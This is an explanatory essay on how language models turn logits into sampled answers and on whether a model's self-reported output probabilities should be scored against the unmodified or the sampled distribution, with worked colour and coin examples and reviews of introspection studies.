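# Which distribution a language model's report of its own output probabilities should be scored against

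## How a language model's scores become an answer, and what a probability report is

A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. In chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, software builds an answer by picking one fragment, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. Because the picks are usually random, the same question can get different answers, and every possible answer has some probability of appearing. Users can also ask a model about these probabilities. For example, before a model names a colour, a user might ask how likely it is to name red, and the model might output "I would answer red with probability 50%."

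A *probability self-report* is a model's statement, in text, of how likely it is to produce a given output. Its *reference target* is the distribution (the list of possible outcomes, with probabilities that sum to 1) against which someone scores it. There are several candidates for this target. The network computes one set of probabilities, and the software around it usually alters them before picking from them. A user who asks for a colour a thousand times and counts the reds gets a frequency that may differ from both. A report of 50% from the same model can therefore be exactly right against one target and well off against another.

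Researchers already make such requests of models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a study of introspection in language models, includes a prompt that presents an ethical dilemma and continues: "Output your probabilities of taking action A vs action B." Another prompt in the study asks the model to predict a particular word of its own answer "at temperature 0", a setting under which the software always picks the most likely option, so the prediction has a definite target. The request for probabilities specifies no setting, so whoever scores the reply has to decide what the two numbers should match.

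### From context to next token

Models read and write *tokens*, units that may be a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, set out how one token comes about. The input is the *context*: the user's question, any instructions the operator has added, and whatever part of the answer already exists. The network processes the context in a *forward pass*, a fixed series of numerical operations, and arrives at a vector $h$ that represents the context as it stands at its last token. It then compares $h$ with a learned vector $w_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The result is a raw score, the *logit*:

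$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is a learned constant for that token. Logits can be negative, and they have no fixed sum. The *softmax* function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to 1. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same constant to all of them does not change any $p_i$. These probabilities, before any sharpening, flattening or truncation, are the *unmodified distribution*.

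The same weights and context give the same logits if the numerical conditions are also the same. In a commercial service those conditions may vary, because providers process many users' requests in batches and, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, the make-up of a batch can shift the logits slightly. The random pick happens later, outside the network, as Gu, De and colleagues (2026) also stress in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. A procedure called the *sampler* adjusts the probabilities and draws the token.

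One adjustment is *temperature*. The sampler divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the unmodified distribution. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which moves probability towards the most likely tokens, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and makes the distribution more even. As $T$ approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$, so software usually treats "temperature 0" as an instruction to always pick the top-scoring token.

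The other adjustment is *truncation*, which comes in two common forms. *Top-k* keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens. *Top-p*, also known as nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens from likeliest to least likely and keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In both cases the sampler gives every token outside the kept group $K$ a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{p_i(T)}{\sum_{j \in K} p_j(T)} \quad \text{for } i \in K$$

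Truncation excludes the many unlikely tokens, any one of which could derail a text. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives an example in which the candidates for the next word are "fox", "dog", "cube" and the Chinese word for fox, which has a probability of 0.162. A smaller nucleus excludes the Chinese word and so removes the risk that the text switches language halfway. It also raises the probability of "fox" from 0.418 to 0.499, because the excluded tokens' probability is redistributed among the remaining ones.

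Temperature and truncation together yield the *sampled distribution*, which the sampler draws from. The sampler lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that interval, and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. It appends the token to the context, and the next forward pass begins. Most answers need many such rounds, and the same answer can be worded in many ways, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls the "Key Problem" of evaluating language models. Whole answers therefore have their own distribution, the *answer distribution*.

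Samplers often apply temperature, top-p and top-k together. For the Qwen3 family of open models, Gu and colleagues use the recommended settings of temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe temperature as set by the user, which was generally right when they wrote it. Some providers have since removed that option. According to the October 7 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 that set temperature, top-p or top-k can fail with an error. Anthropic states that any non-default value causes an error with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Someone who checks a self-report from one of those models by sampling has to use the provider's sampler settings.

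### The same scores under four settings

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Name a colour that some people like best" and has only four answers, each a single token. Let the logits be 2.303 for red, 1.792 for blue, 1.099 for green and 0 for grey. These are the natural logarithms of 10, 6, 3 and 1, chosen so that their exponentials are whole numbers.

| | Red | Blue | Green | Grey | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
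| Logit $z$ | 2.303 | 1.792 | 1.099 | 0 | |
| $e^{z}$ | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| **Temperature 1, no truncation** (divide by 20) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |
| $e^{z/0.5}$ | 100 | 36 | 9 | 1 | 146 |
| **Temperature 0.5** (divide by 146) | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 1 |
| **Top-p 0.9 alone** (10, 6 and 3, divided by 19) | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | 1 |
| **Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.9** (100 and 36, divided by 136) | 0.735 | 0.265 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

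(Some rows miss 1 by a thousandth because of rounding.)

Dividing a logit by 0.5 doubles it, which squares its exponential, so the exponentials 10, 6, 3 and 1 become 100, 36, 9 and 1. Red's probability rises and the others fall. Grey's falls by the largest factor, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 146.

Top-p at 0.9, with the temperature left at 1, keeps red, blue and green and drops grey. Red and blue add up to only 0.80, and green brings the total to 0.95. The three remaining probabilities keep their proportions to one another, and each rises by about 5% of its former value.

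When the sampler applies both settings, it applies the temperature first, following the order that Hydari and Iqbal give. Red and blue then add up to 0.932, enough to reach 0.9 without green. Green therefore cannot appear, however often the user repeats the question, even though it had a 15% chance in the unmodified distribution.

The sentence "I would answer red with probability 50%" is exactly true of the unmodified distribution, but with temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9, the same network with the same logits answers red almost three quarters of the time.

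### What a self-report is not

Instead of a probability self-report, a model can easily give a number that looks very much like one, either its confidence that an answer is correct or its estimate of how often something happens in the world.

For the colour prompt, all three quantities differ. The probability that the model answers "red" is 50% (at temperature 1, without truncation). The probability that "red" is a correct answer is close to 100%, because it is correct if some people like red best, and some do. The share of Americans who like red best is 13%, against 34% for blue and 12% for green, according to *Blue is clearly America's favorite color*, an article from the polling company YouGov. A model that put its own chance of answering "red" at 13% would have given the survey result, and one that put it at 99% would have given its confidence in the answer.

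Each figure also depends on different things. Lowering the temperature changes how often the model answers red but not how many Americans prefer it, while asking about another country changes the share of people but not the model's answers. YouGov's *Why is blue the world's favorite color?* (2015) found that the share of people who like blue best ranged from 23% in Indonesia to 33% in Great Britain across ten countries. Blue would make a poor test item because the model answers blue 30% of the time and 34% of Americans prefer it, so a model that recited the poll figure would appear to report its own probability fairly accurately.

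Many studies measure how confident models are that their answers are correct. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) gave 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the confidence that each model stated. The most accurate model was not the one whose confidence best matched its results, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accordingly. These results don't show whether any of the models could predict which option it would pick. For example, a model that chooses the same wrong option on every run has a 100% chance of giving that answer, even though it has no chance of being right.

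Part of the confusion comes from how researchers measure confidence. Keeling and Street describe three techniques. A researcher can ask the model how sure it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A second technique is to ask the model 100 times who directed the film and, if 95 of the answers are "David Fincher", infer a confidence of about 95%. The third is to show the model the claim that Fincher directed the film and read off the probability of the token "True". The last two techniques measure the model's output, which the researcher then interprets as a degree of belief about the film. Keeling and Street doubt that this interpretation is safe, and they leave open whether language models have degrees of belief at all. That doubt doesn't apply to a model's report of its own output probabilities, because the report is about the output itself. The report is accurate if the model produces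 "David Fincher" with the probability it reported, whatever it may or may not believe.

Estimates about the world cause the opposite mix-up, in which people mistake an accurate number for self-knowledge. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random coin flip 200 times, at temperature 1, and got heads in 85% of the calls. "Heads, 50%" would describe a coin well but not GPT-4o's answers. In another test, the prompt asked for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and all 200 calls returned A. Yet when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, the same model gave 0.7 and 0.3. That reply matched the prompt exactly, but it would have been off by 30 percentage points as a report of what the model would do.

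Jang and colleagues call this gap the "KNOWS/DOES split". Here, "knows" refers to knowledge of the distribution the task specifies or, in their opinion-survey experiments, of how human respondents answered. They did not ask GPT-4o how often it would answer A itself, so the result does not show whether the model could have reported its own collapse onto a single answer.

### Terms for scoring a report

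*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often the outputs occur. For example, of all the outputs to which a model gives an 80% chance, 80% occur. Calibration describes a batch of reports, and it is a fairly weak property. Suppose a model always answers "red" on half of its prompts and never on the other half. It could report a 50% chance of red every time and be perfectly calibrated without being able to predict which prompts would produce red.

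*Total variation distance* compares two whole distributions, $P$ and $Q$. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

$$TV(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. It is 0.235 between the unmodified colour distribution and the one under temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9, so a report that matched the unmodified distribution exactly would still have an error of 0.235 when scored against the sampled one.

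Often a tester can see only the answers and not the probabilities behind them. The usual tool is then a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the report equals the distribution that the outcomes come from. If no other report does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The Brier score is $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the reported probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When red appears with probability $q$, the expected penalty works out as

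$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. But $q$ is whatever probability the sampler in use gives to red. At temperature 1 without truncation, 0.5 is the best possible report. Under temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9, the best report is 0.735, and a report of 0.5 costs 0.055 more on average. A tester who collects answers and applies a proper scoring rule has therefore already chosen a reference target, perhaps without noticing.

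A model can report its output probabilities accurately without introspection. *Privileged access* is knowledge a model has of itself that a similar model or an outside observer lacks. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, borrow the idea from philosophy and use hunger as an example. You know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or your words. For a language model to have privileged access to a quantity, they require that the model can reliably recover it because its internal states encode it, and that an observer who has only the input and output texts cannot.

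Other researchers use a second model as the observer. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, train one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour, then test whether the first model predicts itself better. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes a closer comparison, requiring a model's replies to predict its own probabilities better than would be expected from another model with nearly identical internal knowledge. If another model can guess "red, about half the time" equally well, a correct self-report is not evidence of privileged access.

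A *base model* is a model trained only to predict text. *Post-training* is further training, which can include instruction tuning on examples of requests and good replies, preference optimisation towards answers that people rate highly, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. Post-training changes the weights and hence the logits, so a base model and the chatbot built on it can give "red" quite different probabilities even before a sampler adjusts them.

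## The model's own probabilities before any sampling setting

A probability self-report can be compared most directly with the unmodified distribution, the softmax of the network's logits before the sampler adjusts them. Let $P(t \mid c)$ be the probability that this distribution gives token $t$ after a context $c$. This is a single number only when the weights, the numerical conditions and the exact context are fixed. An extra line in the operator's instructions can change the distribution, and with it the correct report. When $c$ is the colour prompt alone, $P(\text{red} \mid c)$ is 0.50. When a user asks the model how likely it is to answer red, the network processes a different context that contains this question, and the model has to report what would happen if the context were the colour prompt alone.

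If an output has several tokens, its probability is a product, with each token's probability computed after the tokens before it:

$$P(t_1, t_2 \mid c) = P(t_1 \mid c) \times P(t_2 \mid c, t_1)$$

Such products quickly become tiny. Keeling and Street give the example of 50 words that each have a probability of 0.8, whose product is about 0.000014. Software therefore usually adds the natural logarithms of the probabilities, or *log-probabilities*, instead. The 50 words have a log-probability of about −11.16, and a single token with a 50% chance has a log-probability of −0.693.

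The definition excludes every adjustment to the logits, including ones less familiar than temperature and truncation. For example, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes a setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. Adding 0.693 to red's logit alone would double its exponential from 10 to 20 and raise its chance of being sampled from 50% to 67%, but its unmodified probability would still be 50%.

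### Why logits need a temperature

A tester can't score a report against the logits themselves, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose one network gives red a logit of 2.3, and a second gives every colour a logit 5 higher than the first does. The report "my logit for red is 7.3" would be right for the second network and wrong for the first, but a tester couldn't tell the two apart from any number of answers.

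Such a shift does not change the differences between logits. Red's logit exceeds blue's by 0.511, which makes red $e^{0.511/T}$ times as likely as blue at temperature $T$. That is 1.67 times at temperature 1, 2.78 times at 0.5 and 1.29 times at 2. The logits therefore give a different distribution at each temperature, and calling one of them "the model's own" requires a reason.

The usual reason is training. When developers train a base model, they take the softmax of its logits at each position in a text and apply a penalty of $-\log P(t \mid c)$, where $t$ is the token that actually came next. This penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule, so it pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text. This softmax normally doesn't divide the logits by anything, which is the same as using a temperature of 1. If half the texts that begin like the colour prompt continued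 with "red", a perfectly trained base model would give red 0.50 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same logits would give it 0.685, which is a worse forecast of the text.

Temperature 1 is the natural choice only because it is the temperature used in training. If developers had divided the logits by 2 throughout training, the natural choice would be 2. A network with doubled logits, run at temperature 2, has exactly the same probabilities as the original at temperature 1. This argument applies most directly to base models, because reinforcement learning optimises something other than the fit to text.

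### The argument that user settings distort

Keeling and Street arrive at temperature 1 from their doubts about inferring *credences*, or degrees of belief, from the frequency of repeated answers. Their objection has four steps:

1. If a language model has credences, they belong to the model. Keeling and Street presume that its weights encode them.
2. How often the model gives an answer depends in part on the temperature, which the user chooses.
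3. It also depends on truncation. With top-p close to 0, the answers become almost perfectly consistent.
4. The user can therefore change the frequencies without changing the weights, so the frequencies can't reliably indicate a credence.

They also suggest looking for settings that are not arbitrary. For temperature, they propose the value used in training, typically 1, because training corrected the probabilities at that value by trial and error. For truncation, they propose top-p with $p = 1$, which excludes no tokens and samples each according to the network's own probabilities. These two settings leave the distribution unmodified.

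Keeling and Street argue that removing the distortions still does not explain why a degree of belief should show up in the spread of answers. They advise caution until someone gives a positive reason to think it does.

The gap closes when a model reports its own output probabilities, because those can be measured without inferring a belief. Over many independent runs at temperature 1 without truncation, the frequency of a one-token answer converges on that token's probability.

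The problem is in the argument's first step. It is plausible that a belief about a film belongs to the model and that a user can't alter it by changing the temperature, but the user can alter the chance of answering "red" that way. A low temperature may hide a belief, but it makes "red" more likely. The argument is therefore a good reason to score a report against the unmodified distribution if the question was about the network, but it gives no reason to ignore the sampler if the question was about the answers a user will get.

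### Three attempts to read belief from token probabilities

A researcher who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need to count answers and might hope to read its confidence directly from them. Keeling and Street consider three rules for this. The table shows each rule applied to invented probabilities for the first token after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?"

| Token or group | Probability |
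|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| "yes", "sure" and other affirmations | 0.15 |
| "No" and other denials | 0.15 |
| "probably", "unsure" and similar | 0.12 |
| "triangle" and other irrelevant tokens | 0.03 |

The *simple* principle equates the model's credence with the probability of the token "Yes", here 55%. It fails because "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim, and there is no good reason to count only "Yes".

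Under the *additive* principle, the credence is the sum of the probabilities of all affirmative tokens, or 70%. But models also give some probability to tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything, such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke" (Keeling and Street's examples). The model here would therefore have a credence of 70% that Fincher directed the film and 15% that he did not, which add up to only 85%.

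The *normalised* principle fixes this by dividing the affirmations by the affirmations and denials together, which gives $0.70 / 0.85$, or 82%. The rationale is that only tokens that express an attitude to the claim are relevant. But "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express attitudes, and the formula excludes them along with "triangle". Including them is hard because there are then two scales to combine. Keeling and Street know of no obvious way to derive a single credence from a 70% chance of "Yes" and a 12% chance of "probably".

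A model can also give "Yes" a different probability when the same question is reworded, for example as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Any rule tied to one wording therefore favours that wording arbitrarily. If answers can have several tokens, there are also infinitely many ways to say yes.

These are strong objections to reading off beliefs, but for a probability self-report they mostly show how to ask a precise question. The figures 55%, 70% and 82% correctly answer different questions. The chance that the reply starts with exactly "Yes" is 55%, the chance that it starts with an affirmation is 70%, and the chance of an affirmation given that the reply starts with either an affirmation or a denial is 82%. A tester who doesn't specify which chance is meant could mark a report of 70% as 15 points too high or 12 points too low. Anyone who asks a model how likely it is to "say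 yes" also needs a *grouping rule*, a decision about which texts count as the same answer, just as the additive principle does. Rewording the prompt changes the probabilities, but this isn't a problem as long as the report is about one particular prompt.

### The report is also a random draw

The model's reply to "How likely are you to answer red?" is also sampled. Keeling and Street make this point about stated confidence. The model could have given several different figures, each with its own probability, so it is partly luck whether the one it gives is right. This is still true when the model reasons step by step before giving a number.

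Suppose the model, asked about the colour prompt, reports 50% in 60 of 100 runs, 60% in 25 and 40% in 15. Against a true value of 50%, the expected squared error of a report $R$ splits into two parts:

$$E[(R - q)^2] = (E[R] - q)^2 + \text{Var}(R)$$

The average report is 51%, so the first part of the error is only 0.0001. The second part, the variation between runs, is 0.0039, so almost all the error comes from randomly sampling the report. If the tester sets the temperature to 0 and "50" is the most likely number, the model reports 50% every time and the error disappears, although the weights and the target haven't changed. Sampler settings can therefore affect a test through both the target and the report, and scoring against the unmodified distribution removes only the effect on the target.

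How much this matters depends on how widely the replies vary. If a model reports 50% in 99 runs out of 100, a single reply is good enough. Keeling and Street allow that repeated reports might indicate a credence indirectly, for example if 95% is the most frequent reply and nearly all the others fall between 93% and 97%. A tester with access to the network can also read the probabilities of the possible replies directly instead of sampling one.

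### A comparison across 21 open models

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, compares models' answers about sentences and words with the probabilities the models give those same sentences and words before any sampling setting. Because this requires the logits, Song and colleagues used 21 open models from four families (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral), with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They did not train any of the models for the task.

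Their first experiment was about grammar. It used 1,048 pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". Of these, 670 came from BLiMP, a standard collection of such pairs, and 378 from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. For each pair, the researchers computed a *direct* preference from the probabilities of the two sentences:

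$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Song and colleagues then computed a second preference, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, by questioning the model. Eight prompts asked, in different ways, which sentence was better or whether a sentence was acceptable, and the model had to respond with "1" or "2". They took the difference between the log-probabilities of the two digits instead of sampling a response. For questions that showed both sentences, they averaged over the two possible orders to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

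All the models did better than chance with both methods. Models under 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, and larger ones were more accurate when the models answered questions. But the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only around 0.25. Kappa can be this low even when raw agreement is high. If each method picked the acceptable sentence 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agreed on 86.5%.

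Low agreement doesn't rule out privileged access, because a model's answers might still match its own probabilities better than they match any other model's. To test this, Song and colleagues correlated the answers of each model A with the sentence probabilities of each model B, including the cases where A and B were the same model. They used the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since a pair that every model gets right provides no evidence about self-knowledge.

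This comparison is difficult because a model always resembles itself. A small Qwen model might predict its own probabilities better than those of a huge Llama model simply because the two models learned different things about English. The study therefore controlled for similarity in two ways. It sorted the pairs of models into five classes: a model with itself, two models that differ only in their random seed, the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, other members of a family, and unrelated models. It also measured similarity directly, as the correlation between the two models' $\Delta\text{Direct}$ values.

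The researchers found no sign of privileged access, which would have made a model's answers match its own probabilities better than its similarity to other models would predict. One model's answers did match another's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike, so the questions were eliciting real linguistic knowledge. But all the correlations were weak, and on the 294 pairs they never exceeded 0.25, even when the answers and probabilities came from the same model.

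After controlling for similarity, self-prediction was slightly worse than expected, by about 0.05 in correlation compared with unrelated models or other members of the same family. This shortfall deserves little weight because every model has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, and a straight-line regression may fit poorly at the end of the scale.

The OLMo models provide a cleaner test. The researchers had versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters that were trained on the same data in a different order, so they were about as similar as language models get. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of the other OLMo models. The estimated advantage in correlation ranged from −0.011 to 0.008, depending on the test items, and was never statistically significant.

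A judgement about grammar might be an unusually demanding kind of self-knowledge, so the second experiment used plain word prediction. Each item was the beginning of a sentence with two possible last words, for example "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their", followed by "base" or "untrained". There were 1,000 items in each of four sets:

- Sentences from Wikipedia, which the models had probably seen in training.
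- News from late October 2024, which they probably had not.
- Nonsense sentences, made by replacing each word in the news items with a random one of the same part of speech.
- Sequences of random words.

The last two sets address a weakness of ordinary text. When one word is clearly correct, every good model gives it the highest probability and also picks it when asked, so each model's probabilities predict the other models' answers and self-knowledge is hard to detect. A random sequence has no correct ending, so a model that picked the ending it gave the highest probability would stand out, but none did. The result was the same in all four sets, and the researchers also found no evidence of introspection when they looked only at the largest models.

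### What log-probability differences leave open

None of the models in this study stated a percentage. The study measures the difference between two log-probabilities, which doesn't determine the probabilities themselves. For example, the difference is 0.511 whether red is at 50% and blue at 30%, or red is at 5% and blue at 3%. Even a perfect match would have shown only that a model's answers reflect which of two outputs it favours and how strongly. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If a model's answers consistently implied differences ten times as large as the real ones, the correlation would still be 1, but percentages based on those answers would be badly wrong.

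The measure can't separate one temperature from another either, at least for single tokens. At temperature $T$,

$$\log P_T(w_1 \mid c) - \log P_T(w_2 \mid c) = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{T}$$

so halving the temperature doubles every difference and leaves the signs, the kappa and the correlation as they were. (Whole sentences are less simple, because temperature acts at every token.) The word-prediction experiment would have had practically the same result against a target at temperature 0.5 as at temperature 1. It bears on whether models have privileged access to their preferences, and is silent on which distribution a stated percentage would fit best.

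The wording of the questions is another limit. Most of the grammar prompts asked about English rather than about the model. A model can correctly call a rare sentence grammatical and also give it a low probability without being wrong about itself. Other prompts, such as "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?", were much closer to asking for a self-report. The main analysis averaged the correlations over all the prompts, so it has no separate result for the ones that asked models about themselves.

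Song and colleagues note that their result is null and that larger, closed models might do better. The models they tested date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. Still, any later claim of privileged access should have to meet the demanding standard of the near-twin comparison. *Looking Inward* reported that models predict their own behavior better than other models do, but those models were first trained to make such predictions, and the study did not control for similarity in this way.

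### What providers reveal in late 2026

Scoring a report against the unmodified distribution requires access to it. With an open model, anyone can run the network and read every logit, but a tester can still mistake which distribution the software returns. By default, vLLM, a program for running language models, returns log-probabilities from the raw output, before temperature and similar adjustments. According to its documentation, they therefore differ from the probabilities used in sampling. At temperature 0.5, vLLM would list red at −0.693 (50%) but draw it 68.5% of the time. A tester who wants the adjusted values has to switch to a different mode.

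Access to the leading closed models is much more limited. OpenAI lets developers request the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. A token outside the top 20 gets a placeholder value of −9999. The reference page includes a sample response to "Hello!" in which the log-probabilities for the first token are −0.317 for "Hello" and −1.319 for "Hi", or 73% and 27%. Those values are enough to score a report about the first word of the greeting.

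But this option isn't available for OpenAI's strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in October 2026, developers must remove the log-probability settings, along with temperature and top-p, from any request that has the model reason before it answers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning turned off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't, so those two return no log-probabilities.

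Anthropic's interface appears to offer no log probabilities for any model, so a tester can only estimate the probabilities from repeated answers. The request options in Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby software library, include no "logprobs" setting. Anthropic also tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, from Amazon's cloud service, specifies that Fable 5.1's temperature must be 1.0 or unset and its top-p must be 0.99 or unset. These restrictions suggest that Claude's answers come from something close to the unmodified distribution, though a top-p of 0.99 would still exclude some of the least likely tokens.

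The documentation of LangChain, a third-party software library, describes an option for Google's models that returns the log-probabilities of the top 1 to 20 candidates at each step. Some current Gemini models may not support it.

Some providers reveal probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a coin flip but not for many other questions. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts about chance, such as rolling a die or picking a book of the Bible. Both providers had this limit, so the researchers grouped the remaining probability as "other", which they note probably makes the models look slightly more predictable than they are. They also had no log-probabilities for multi-token answers that the model could have given but didn't.

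A token missing from the list has a probability of at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%, because at least 20 others are at least as likely. A report of 30% for such a token must be wrong, while a report of 2% might be right or might be far too high. For tokens on the list, log-probabilities are more informative than a handful of samples. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin five times with the word "fair" in the prompt and five times without it, and got heads every time. A real coin would land heads five times in a row about 3% of the time, so the five flips with "fair" in the prompt could have been chance. But the log-probabilities showed that GPT-4.1 gave heads a probability of about 99.9% even when the prompt called for a fair coin.

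When a model reasons before answering, more access would not provide a single figure for how likely it is to answer "red". The first token after the prompt may begin the reasoning instead of the answer, and the probability of "red" depends on what the reasoning contains. It might be 90% after one line of thought and 10% after another. The unmodified distribution is still exact at every token, but the overall probability of answering "red" is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced.

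## The distribution after temperature, top-k and top-p

A user who asks how likely a model is to answer "red" usually wants to know what answers to expect, and the sampled distribution determines that. For example, a report of 15% for green would match the unmodified distribution exactly, but with temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9, a user who ran the colour prompt a thousand times would get fewer than 150 greens.

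The network needs a sampler to produce an answer, and the unmodified distribution is the sampled distribution at one setting. If the user's software has a different setting, a tester who uses the unmodified distribution scores the report against the answers of a system that the user isn't talking to.

### One network, two coins

In *Heads or Tails*, Simmons (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token paired with a sampling function, which uses a random number to pick a token. With the random numbers treated as inputs, the rest of the system is deterministic, so Simmons can describe it as a causal chain from the prompt and the random numbers to the text.

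The test case is a fair coin. An observer sends the prompts "flip a coin", "toss a coin" and "simulate a coin" equally often, and counts the token "Heads" as heads and "Tails" as tails. The system simulates the coin for this observer if the results match the distribution the observer expects, which is 50% heads and 50% tails.

Simmons supposes a network that gives "Heads" 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49 after all three prompts, and pairs it with two samplers. Greedy sampling always takes the most likely token, so every toss comes up heads. The total variation distance from a fair coin is then 0.500, the maximum for a two-sided coin. With top-2 sampling (top-k with $k = 2$), the distance in a trial run was only about 0.011, nearly all of it due to the network's slight bias. So the same probabilities can produce nearly fair tosses or all heads, depending on the sampler. The network's probabilities matter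 too, since top-2 sampling would give a heavily biased coin if the network gave "Heads" 0.9.

A report of "heads, 51%" from this network would be right if the software used top-2 sampling and 49 points too low if it used greedy sampling.

The probabilities in the example are invented, and whether to include the sampler is a matter of definition, so Simmons doesn't refute Keeling and Street's argument that user settings distort what belongs to the model. But the example does show that "you" in "how likely are you to say heads?" can refer either to the network or to the whole system that replies.

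One drawback of this target is that the correct report changes with the settings, so the same sentence can be true for one user and false for another, and a model may not be able to know its settings. Another is that at low temperatures, a small change in the logits can change the target dramatically. Under greedy sampling, the only correct reports are 100% and 0%. In Simmons's example, the logit for "Heads" is just 0.04 higher than the logit for "Tails". If a change in the batch of requests moved that gap by 0.05 in favour of tails, the unmodified probability of heads would fall from 51% to 49.75%, while the greedy target would fall from 100% to 0%. A test at temperature 0 therefore measures whether the model can predict which answer has the highest logit, which is worth knowing but provides little evidence about whether it can report probabilities.

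### The order of temperature and truncation

"Temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9" still doesn't pick out a single distribution. Red has a probability of 0.735 if the sampler applies temperature first, as in the formulas of Hydari and Iqbal. If it truncates first, top-p keeps red, blue and green, as it does at temperature 1. Temperature then squares their exponentials of 10, 6 and 3:

$$\tilde{p}_{\text{red}} = \frac{100}{100 + 36 + 9} = 0.690$$

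Green, which could never appear in the other order, now turns up in about 62 of every 1,000 answers.

The order matters because top-p depends on how quickly the probabilities add up. At a low temperature, fewer tokens are needed to reach 0.9. A high temperature can bring in tokens that top-p would have removed:

| Settings | Applied first | Red | Blue | Green | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9 | Temperature | 0.735 | 0.265 | 0 | 0 |
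| Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9 | Top-p | 0.690 | 0.248 | 0.062 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.9 | Temperature | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.9 | Top-p | 0.431 | 0.334 | 0.236 | 0 |

Top-k doesn't have this problem with temperature, because it goes by rank and temperature never changes the ranking. But the order of top-k and top-p can matter. Suppose a sampler applies top-k with $k = 2$ to the unmodified colour probabilities and rescales, which puts red at 0.625 and blue at 0.375. Top-p at 0.6 then keeps only red, so the model answers red every time. In the reverse order, top-p keeps both red and blue, because red's original probability of 0.50 is below 0.6. Top-k then has nothing left to remove, and red's probability after rescaling is 0.625.

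The server included with llama.cpp, a program for running open models, applies temperature last by default, after top-k and top-p, according to the guide *Sampling args in llama-server*. Moving a model to this server from a program that applies temperature first can therefore change the target distribution, even if every setting stays the same.

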